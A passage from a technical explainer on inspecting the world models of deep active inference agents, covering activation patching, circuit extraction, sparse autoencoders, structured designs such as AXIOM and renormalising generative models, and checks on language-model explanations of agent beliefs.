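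This doesn't apply to Fountas and colleagues' agent, which has no memory vector and passes everything from one step to the next through ten numbers. Even in an RSSM, the first thing to try is probing the memory vector as well as the stochastic state, which takes much less work than reverse-engineering the network.

The remaining argument for mechanistic interpretability is that tests on sampled inputs don't cover new ones. This applies most to the transition network, because planners tend to choose plans that score well because of its errors. However, interpretability methods also rely on sampled inputs. An explanation that fits those samples helps with new inputs only if the inspector can use it to predict what the network will do on them, and then check the prediction.

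### How the agent's design reduces the work

Because the roles of these networks are known, an inspector can compare their outputs with reference answers, which an ordinary network lacks. Refining the encoder's output gives a better belief for any observation, so an inspector can measure the encoder's error without knowing how the encoder works. Similarly, an inspector can check a policy network against a planner. The transition network's predictions are harder to check when they concern actions the agent didn't take.

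Small networks can also be tested broadly. With ten latent dimensions, ten values per dimension and four actions, there are 40 billion combinations. At a million predictions per second, an inspector could run them all in about 11 hours and search for places where a small change in the state causes a sudden change in the prediction, though such a coarse grid could miss a narrow fault. The driving agent of Kwon and colleagues has a latent state of 320 numbers, so even a grid this coarse would have $10^{320}$ states.

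The decoder helps inspection by turning an altered latent state into an image, but not every world model has one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that drop image reconstruction. One learns by predicting the encoder's next output, and the other by matching the latent state to the encoder's current output. An inspector could train a decoder on the frozen latent states of such an agent, though that decoder could also omit information.

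Free energy terms can also give early signs of failure, although they are easy to misread. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) studied DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated robot in a maze almost never receives a reward. The agent's imagined rewards were 50 times higher than its real ones. A collapse in the KL term predicted this failure 50,000 training steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. This is a preprint by an independent researcher about one environment, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other agents.

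A low KL term is normally a good sign, but it can also mean that the encoder puts hardly any information from the observation into the stochastic state. An inspector should therefore also check the reconstruction error and test the imagined states.

The number in a training log may also differ from the free energy in the equations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced DreamerV3, weights the part of the KL loss that trains the transition network at 1 and the part that trains the encoder at 0.1. It also uses "free bits", which stop the loss from penalising small divergences. An inspector who uses the KL term as a check should recompute it without these adjustments.

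### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a network into another and measuring how the output changes. Unlike shifting an activation along a probe's direction, it requires no probe and uses values the network produced itself, but it requires two runs that differ in a known way.

For the robot with the pot, an inspector could proceed as follows.

1. Make two recordings that end with the same camera image, a pot with its lid on. In one, someone put a ball in the pot beforehand. In the other, the pot is empty.
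2. Take the final latent state from the "empty" recording, apply the transition network with the action "lift the lid", and decode the result. Use an image classifier to estimate the probability that the decoded image contains a ball.
3. Repeat this, but first replace one part of the latent state with the same part from the "ball" recording.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two recordings the replacement recovers.

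With $M$ as the classifier's probability and $S$ as the part copied, the recovery is

$$R(S) = \frac{M(\text{empty, with } S \text{ from ball}) - M(\text{empty})}{M(\text{ball}) - M(\text{empty})}$$

The results might look like this.

| Part copied from the "ball" recording | Probability of a ball | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stochastic state | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Memory vector | 0.82 | 0.90 |
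| Ten units of the memory vector | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both parts | 0.90 | 1 |

The transition network's prediction here comes mostly from the memory vector, and ten of the vector's units account for most of the effect. The inspector can then patch the transition network's hidden units in the same way to follow the information from those units to the output. Barez and colleagues warn that this measure becomes unreliable when the two original runs give nearly the same output, because its denominator is then close to zero.

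Duplicate information can make patching results misleading. Suppose two memory units both record the ball, and the network predicts a ball if either one is on. Copying one unit from the "ball" run into the "empty" run makes the network predict a ball, so that unit looks fully responsible. Copying it in the other direction changes nothing, because the other unit is still on, so it looks irrelevant. An inspector should patch in both directions and also try copying units in groups.

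Patching may also put the agent in a state it would never reach. If the memory vector records a ball but the stochastic state records an empty pot, the network's response to the contradiction might reveal little about how it normally works.

Patching every unit separately takes a lot of computation in a large language model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes how researchers moved to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. This is faster but less exact, because it treats the network as linear near its current state. With a small transition network, an inspector can skip the approximation and run every patch, since testing 256 memory units on 100 pairs of recordings requires only 25,600 predictions.

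The structure of the memory can help too. DreamerV3 updates its memory with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which in its basic form mixes the old memory with a newly computed candidate $c_t$:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot c_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a vector of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A gate near 0 preserves the old value. After 15 steps, a unit keeps 86% of its original value if its gate stays at 0.01, and 21% if its gate stays at 0.1. An inspector can therefore log the gates to see which units hold information over many steps, before knowing what that information is.

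The gates also make individual memory units more meaningful than the coordinates of a Gaussian latent state. The GRU gates each unit's value separately, and rotating the memory would mix those values, so the network's computation depends on these particular axes. Barez and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A unit may still not have a single meaning, because it can respond to several unrelated things.

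### Extracting a circuit

A circuit consists of the components of a network, such as units, and the connections between them that together carry out a particular behaviour. Patching finds components that matter to that behaviour. Circuit extraction also removes everything else and checks whether the behaviour remains.

A method called ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the network's behaviour hardly changes. The result can depend on the order of removal. Another method, which could be applied to the robot's transition network, learns which weights to keep.

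1. Choose a behaviour, such as predicting a ball under the lid, and collect recordings that exercise it.
2. Freeze the weights $\theta$ and multiply each one by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. Train the mask to keep the output close to the original while removing as many weights as possible.
4. Round the mask values to 0 or 1 and test the remaining network on new recordings.

The training loss could be

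$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\theta \odot m}(x)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours a small circuit.

It is necessary to test a circuit both by running it alone and by removing it from the full network, because a circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the only part that produces it. Suppose the full network assigns a probability of 0.90 to a ball being in the pot when one is there, and 0.10 when the pot is empty. If the circuit alone gives 0.85 when the ball is there, it recovers 94% of the difference. But if removing the circuit lowers the full network's probability only to 0.60, the remaining weights still produce 63% of the difference without it. An inspector who read only the circuit would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear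 when the circuit fails.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient. Learned masks usually give smaller circuits than the other methods, but the result can depend on randomness and on training settings such as the learning rate. With a small network, an inspector can repeat the extraction with many random seeds and keep only the connections that recur.

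### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Among agents studied in published interpretability work, DreamerV3 is the closest to a deep active inference agent. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), a NeurIPS mechanistic interpretability workshop paper, investigated how the agent stores information and uses it to pursue a goal. Sobotka used gradient descent to select circuits and found ones that retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

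In a model with 10 million parameters, a circuit with 0.16% of them would have 16,000. An inspector could search or edit it much more easily than the whole model, but nobody could understand it by reading the weights one at a time. Sobotka also used the circuits to change the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%. This is good evidence that the circuits are connected to behaviour, and it shows that they can be useful even when nobody has fully explained them.

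Another result from the study makes the 0.16% figure harder to interpret. The circuits emerged early in training, and applying them as masks to undertrained models improved those models. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore improve performance, even though the kept weights don't change. A circuit may perform the task well partly because of how it was selected, so its success doesn't prove that the full agent computes its actions in the same way.

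An inspector could check this by running the same search on a copy of the agent with random weights. If a circuit of similar size also performed well there, the search itself would explain much of the result. They could also compare the circuit's predictions with the full agent's at every step, because two networks can complete the same task while storing different information.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published circuit-level study of a deep active inference agent. The methods should transfer to agents with an RSSM, such as the driving agent of Kwon and colleagues, because they depend on the network's structure rather than on whether the agent maximises reward or minimises EFE. The circuits may differ in size, however, because an agent that also seeks information might need to remember what it has already checked, which an agent that only maximises reward could often ignore.

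### Sparse autoencoders

Patching and circuit extraction show which parts of a network matter, but an inspector still has to work out what those parts represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to break a vector of activations into features that are each active on only some inputs. It is useful when a network stores more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose two memory units store three facts about the road, each as a different direction.

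| Fact | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first unit responds to all three facts, so it has no single meaning. But if only one fact is true, the two values together show which one. If all three are true, the directions add up to zero and the memory looks the same as when none is true. Superposition therefore works best for facts that are rarely true together.

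To apply an SAE to a memory vector $h$ of 256 numbers, an inspector could take these steps.

1. Run the agent in many situations and save its memory vectors.
2. Train a network $E$ that turns each vector into, say, 2,048 feature values $z = E(h)$, and a matrix $D$ that turns them back into 256 numbers.
3. Look at the camera images from the moments when each feature was most active, and propose a meaning for it.
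4. Raise or remove the feature in the memory vector, run the transition network, and check whether the prediction changes as that meaning implies.

The standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error makes the features reconstruct the memory, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Training also has to keep the length of each column of $D$ constant. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every feature value and enlarge the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the features sparser. The same procedure works on a hidden layer of the encoder.

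An SAE also uses amortized inference, since $E$ learns to output the feature values in a single pass. Older methods searched for the best feature values separately for each vector, and Barez and colleagues say this search is too slow for modern language models. For a small agent, an inspector could run it on selected vectors to measure the SAE's amortization gap. Without this check, the inspector might mistake the SAE's errors for the agent's.

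SAEs also suit some quantities better than others, because their features are easiest to understand as answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a red light. A ball's horizontal position is always present and varies continuously, so an SAE might split it into many features that each cover a small range. The inspector would then have to work out that these features belong together, while a linear probe could read the position directly. A poorly tuned SAE can also waste much of its capacity. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10% and 50% of its features may rarely or never activate.

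In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features make better probes, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average performance was slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone.

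SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. When the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. This is a concern for world models because imagined states can differ from the filtered states that an inspector would probably use to train the SAE.

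Kantamneni and colleagues studied only language models, and their test favours ordinary probes in one respect, because it supplies a label for every quantity. If an inspector has labels for obstacles, these results are a good reason to train an ordinary probe first. An SAE could still help find something nobody thought to label, such as the corridor lamp, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines also matched SAEs at spotting misleading correlations in their datasets.

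Less evidence comes from sequence models that, like an RSSM, carry a state from one step to the next. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) studied such models and rates the match between features and task labels at 0.87 for features from SAEs and 0.82 for features from linear probes. The score is only 0.40 for features that capture how the sequence changes over time, which are the ones an inspector would most want to find in a transition network.

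### Data, names and multi-step plans

Robots can make these methods harder to apply. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with single neurons in models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. They avoided SAEs because training them requires a lot of data and the features vary with the dataset. The models still have a vocabulary, so the researchers could name a neuron by the words it made more likely.

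They then activated groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" in simulated tasks. Activating the "fast" groups moved the end of the robot's arm 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. Intervening on named internal features can therefore change how a robot moves without retraining. Most deep active inference agents have no vocabulary, so an inspector would have to name features from decoded images or labelled recordings. A simulated agent can at least generate as many recordings as an SAE needs, which is much harder for a physical arm like Fujii and Murata's.

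Long plans add another difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit methods explain how a language model produces a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is much harder to explain. The same transition network makes every prediction in a 15-step plan, but a circuit that explains the first step may not explain the tenth, by which point the imagined state has drifted and different hidden units may be active. An inspector should therefore extract circuits at several points in the plan.

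Internal analysis and ordinary tests work best together. In the driving example, an inspector could patch each part of the transition network's input in turn and find that the predicted obstacle depends on the brake instead of the current state. That suggests the network will fail to predict the obstacle when the car accelerates, which the inspector can confirm by running it with an obstacle ahead and the accelerate action. Finding this fault doesn't require understanding all 280,000 weights. If a designer then retrains the network on recordings with more varied actions, they can run the same input again to check whether the fault is gone.

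## Designs that keep the agent's states named

The methods so far are all applied after training, when the agent's latent states have no names. A designer who knows in advance which variables an inspector will need can build named states for them into the agent. Doing so requires someone to supply labels, reduces performance somewhat, or narrows the range of tasks.

| Design | Where the names come from | Main cost |
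|---|---|---|
| Supervised output head | An extra loss ties part of the latent state to labelled data | Labels for every named quantity |
| Discrete latent states | People name each value by looking at the observations that go with it | Coarser states, and new naming work after each training run |
| Structured model without deep networks | The equations fix what some variables represent | The task has to fit the equations |
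| Planning over a named discrete model | The designer lists every state | The states have to be few and known in advance |

### Supervised output heads

A supervised output head is an extra output that training compares with a labelled quantity. Take the earlier agent that watches a shape with horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$. A designer can reserve its first latent coordinate, $z_1$, for horizontal position by adding a penalty to the free energy:

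$$\mathcal{L} = F + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(z_1 - x)^2\big]$$

The agent with the latent state $(x, y)$ has zero penalty. The rotated agent, whose first coordinate is $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$, has a mean squared error of 0.59. Free energy alone couldn't distinguish these two agents, but the penalty is lower for the one whose first coordinate is horizontal position.

This works because the penalty applies to a single coordinate. If the head is instead a network that reads the whole latent state, it is a probe trained together with the agent. It can undo the rotation itself, so neither agent is penalized. The latent state then contains horizontal position, but no coordinate is reserved for it.

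A head covers only its own label, so naming one of ten latent dimensions leaves the other nine free to mix with each other. Those nine, or the memory vector in an RSSM, may also hold a second copy of the horizontal position. Changing $z_1$ might then not change the action, even if the agent uses position.

The label also has to measure what the designer intends, or a coordinate called "door open" may track the corridor lamp instead. A simulator can supply labels automatically, but someone has to annotate recordings from a physical robot. A small weight $\lambda$ ties the coordinate only loosely to its name, while a large one can make the encoder neglect other details.

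An accurate head doesn't ensure that the agent uses the information. The simulated driver's obstacle head, for example, didn't lead it to avoid obstacles. For a named quantity to affect plans, a designer should train the head on imagined states as well as filtered ones, and give the named coordinate directly to the part of the agent that scores actions.

### Discrete latent states

A categorical latent variable takes one of a fixed number of values, so no continuous rotation can blend it with another variable. An inspector can collect all the frames where a variable had a particular value and look for what they have in common. If every frame with value 3 shows a pot with its lid on, "lid on" is a reasonable name. Naming the 256 combinations in the slow layer of Fujii and Murata's robot this way would take a few days, but naming the 16 million in its fast layer isn't feasible.

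However, training can still mix facts across several discrete variables. Suppose a door can be open or closed, a lamp can be on or off, and all four combinations are equally common. One agent might use one binary variable for the door and another for the lamp. A second agent might use one for the door and another for whether the door and lamp match (open and on, or closed and off). Both codes distinguish all four situations. Two binary variables can distinguish the four situations in 24 ways, and only 8 of those give the door and the lamp a variable each.

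A learned discrete state therefore has no name until someone inspects it and gives it one, and that name may be only roughly right. For example, value 3 might cover frames with the lid on as well as a few where the arm hides the pot. Retraining can also change what every value stands for.

Discrete states suit yes-or-no facts better than positions. If a designer divides a one-metre-square workspace into 10-centimetre squares, one ball's position has 100 possible values, and two balls' positions have 10,000 possible combinations. Moving a ball nine centimetres within a square doesn't change the state, but moving it a millimetre across a border does.

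### AXIOM

A more radical option is to drop the deep networks. *AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at VERSES, describes a four-part active inference agent built from Gaussian mixture models, which explain data as coming from several overlapping clusters. The agent learns simple video games from pixels without neural networks or gradient descent.

1. The slot model treats each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for location, and groups the pixels into objects.
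2. The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The transition model keeps a library of simple motions and applies one of them to each object.
4. The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next, and what reward follows, from the object's state, its type, the nearest other object and the action.

Position, colour and shape have names because the equations in the slot model fix which numbers determine where a cluster of pixels lies, what colour it has and how far it spreads. Training can't rotate them. The motions are also easy to read, because each is linear:

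$$x_t = D_l\, x_{t-1} + b_l$$

If $D_l$ leaves an object's features unchanged and $b_l$ adds 0.05 to its horizontal coordinate, the object moves sideways by 0.05 per frame.

AXIOM has no encoder, so it has no amortization gap. It updates its beliefs for each frame by reducing free energy. Those beliefs can still be inaccurate, because AXIOM makes only one update per frame and treats objects as independent of each other in its posterior.

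The paper tests AXIOM on ten games with single-colour objects, allowing 10,000 steps of play in each. It compares AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a reward-maximising agent with no world model. The table gives each agent's average total reward over ten runs, and includes a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
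| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

The paper says that AXIOM does as well as or better than both baselines in every game, but its average is lower than both on Cross and Drive. AXIOM beats both baselines on these two games when it ignores information gain, so the structured model doesn't seem to be the cause. The paper explains that curiosity can draw the agent to informative situations that carry penalties. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. AXIOM's advantage in score applies to this short training budget, because with more play the baselines improve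 on the games where they had seemed no better than random.

The structure also helps people see what the agent has learned. For Impact, the paper plots the recurrent model's clusters at their screen positions and colours them by expected reward. A cluster at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball, predicts a penalty.

Still, much of what AXIOM learns has no name. An object type is a numbered cluster of colours and shapes, and a motion is a numbered pair $D_l, b_l$. The paper suggests descriptions such as "ball in free flight", but a person has to supply them. The number of types also depends on a threshold the designer sets, so two shades of red could be one type or two. When the experimenters changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM created new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Because colour and shape are named variables, the experimenters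 could make a targeted fix by restricting the identity model to shape.

Even a named variable can be wrong. If two touching objects have the same colour, the slot model might group them into one slot, and that slot's "position" would then be a point between them.

The larger drawback is that these designs suit a narrower range of tasks. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that AXIOM assumes separate objects, few interactions and piecewise linear motion, as in arcade games. A robot that has to remember a ball hidden under a lid or fold a towel would need different assumptions. *AXIOM* lists its hand-engineered assumptions as a limitation and leaves Atari and Minecraft to future work.

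### Renormalising generative models

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general structure called a renormalising generative model. This is a stack of discrete models in which each level summarises small groups of states from the level below. The paper applies it to handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, jazz and Atari-like games.

For the MNIST digits, the program builds the model as follows.

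1. It divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of basic patterns, rounding every amount to one of seven values.
2. It groups neighbouring blocks and creates a state for each distinct combination of values that appears in a group.
3. It groups those groups in the same way until one state describes the whole image.

Thirteen examples of each digit gave 130 whole-image states. Friston and colleagues then added a top level of ten states linked to the digit labels, which serves the same purpose as a supervised head. After training on 10,000 images, the model classified 95.1% of 1,000 new images correctly. Accuracy was 99.8% on the half of these new images that best fit the model.

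The second figure needs caution, because leaving out hard images raises the accuracy of most classifiers. Free energy is still useful for flagging images unlike any digit the model has learned. Friston and colleagues decline to benchmark the method because, they argue, the aim of active inference is to maximise model evidence rather than accuracy.

Only the ten states at the top have names. Below them are the 130 whole-image states, about a thousand states for parts of images, and over 6,000 for the smallest blocks. An inspector can follow the probability tables down from any of these numbered states to the image it produces, but a person still has to supply a description such as "a curve in the upper left".

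In Pong, the choice of training data also limits what an inspector can learn from the model. Friston and colleagues selected 1,024 of 21,280 frames of random play, keeping only sequences that led from one successful hit to the next without a miss. The model contains only paths between hits, so an inspector can't use it to see what the agent expects after a miss.

*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python reimplementation of the method and explains that each learned state is the index of a pattern that has occurred. If a pair of binary pixels shows (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, the program records the states 1, 2, 2 and 3.

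They also found that the original code doesn't follow the published equations exactly. The equations average the logarithms of uncertain probabilities, while the code takes the logarithm of the average. Suppose two states are equally likely, and light and dark have a count of 10 each in one state and 1 each in the other, so the average probability of light is 0.5 in both. When the agent observes light, the code leaves its belief in each state at 0.50. The equations raise the belief in the state with more data to 0.57, because they penalise uncertainty about the probabilities. Anyone checking a logged belief against the published equations could therefore mistake this difference for an error.

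The program can also discard uncertainty as it builds the levels. If a block fits one pattern with probability 0.51 and another with 0.49, the program may pass only the first to the level above, as though that match were certain.

The Python version reproduces three demonstrations, including a drone and a Pong-like game. Zaghw and colleagues say this confirms their translation, not the method. They list comparisons with task-specific baselines as a next step, so it is still largely unknown how much performance this design loses.

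### Planning over named states

The most readable design keeps the agent discrete and improves how it plans. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024) write in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* that agents scaled up with neural networks, such as the one Fountas and colleagues built, have "limited explainability". The agent in the 2024 paper moves through a grid, and each state is a location in that grid.

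The agent combines two ways of choosing an action. A planner calculates EFE by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the planning horizon and avoids listing every sequence of actions. A table of experience instead stores how strongly the agent favours each action at each location. The agent combines their probabilities using a bias parameter $\beta$, which can differ between locations:

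$$P(u \mid s) \propto P_{\text{experience}}(u \mid s)^{1-\beta}\; P_{\text{plan}}(u \mid s)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the agent only plans, and at $\beta = 0$ it relies only on experience. The bias starts at 0.5 and moves towards whichever method is more decisive:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\,\big[H(P_{\text{experience}}) - H(P_{\text{plan}})\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is low when one action has nearly all the probability, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from experience, and 0.6 and 0.4 from the planner. The entropies are 0.33 and 0.67, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the bias falls from 0.5 to 0.465.

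A second parameter, called risk (not the risk term in expected free energy), controls learning from experience. It jumps to 0.9 when the agent is at the start or its action has a bad result, and otherwise falls as the agent approaches the time of its reward. The agent strengthens its recent choices when risk is below 0.5 and weakens them when it is above 0.5.

In the main test, the agent spent 300 episodes in an easy grid where the shortest route took four steps. The grid then changed to a maze of 900 locations, where the shortest route took 47 steps and random movement took about 9,000. Risk fell quickly towards zero in the easy grid and rose sharply after the change. The bias never rose above 0.5, but it was higher for an agent that planned 50 steps ahead than for agents that planned 25 or 5. Paul and colleagues conclude that the agent eventually relies on experience and that planning helps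 it learn faster.

These readings are useful and require no probes, but they explain less than their names suggest. The bias tracks how decisive each method is, not how accurate. Just after the grid changes, old experience may be decisive but wrong, and the formula would still give it more weight. The rise in risk shows that the agent is failing to reach its goal, which is already clear from its longer episodes. Each entry in the table of experience has a named location and action, but it doesn't record which past events produced it.

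The experiments don't test perception, because Paul and colleagues give the agent its true location at every step. The readable model therefore leaves out the hard part of a camera-based task, which is working out the state from an image. A designer could add an encoder that turns images into locations, but that would bring back the amortization gap and require labels for training. Size is also a constraint. With four actions, a full transition table for the maze has 3.24 million entries, although an inspector usually needs only the few for the agent's current location.

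### Describing beliefs in words

Named states are still hard to read for someone who doesn't know the model. Albarracin and colleagues, who claim that active inference agents are transparent, propose a design in which a higher level of the generative model takes the beliefs of the level below as its data. The agent can then form beliefs about its own beliefs and about where its attention is, and an added language model turns these into an explanation for the user.

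The quality of such an explanation depends on what the language model receives. From the door robot it would get "open: 0.63", but from a deep agent it might get ten unnamed numbers. It could write a sentence about either, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence that the ten numbers had no agreed meaning. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) audited such explanations in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. In every failure they observed, the explanation was fluent and wrong.

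When an agent's states are named, a short program can print its beliefs, EFE terms and chosen action in fixed sentences, without a language model. If a designer wants freer explanations, the program can print these values beside each explanation so that a reader can compare the two.

Matching an explanation's numbers to the log isn't enough, because the explanation can include the correct belief and still give the wrong reason for an action. Suppose a language model generates the explanation that the door robot pushed because it believed the door was probably open. The log shows a belief of 0.63, so the explanation looks accurate, but raising that belief makes the robot *less* likely to push. An inspector can catch this mistake only by changing the belief and rerunning the choice, which takes seconds when the belief is named.
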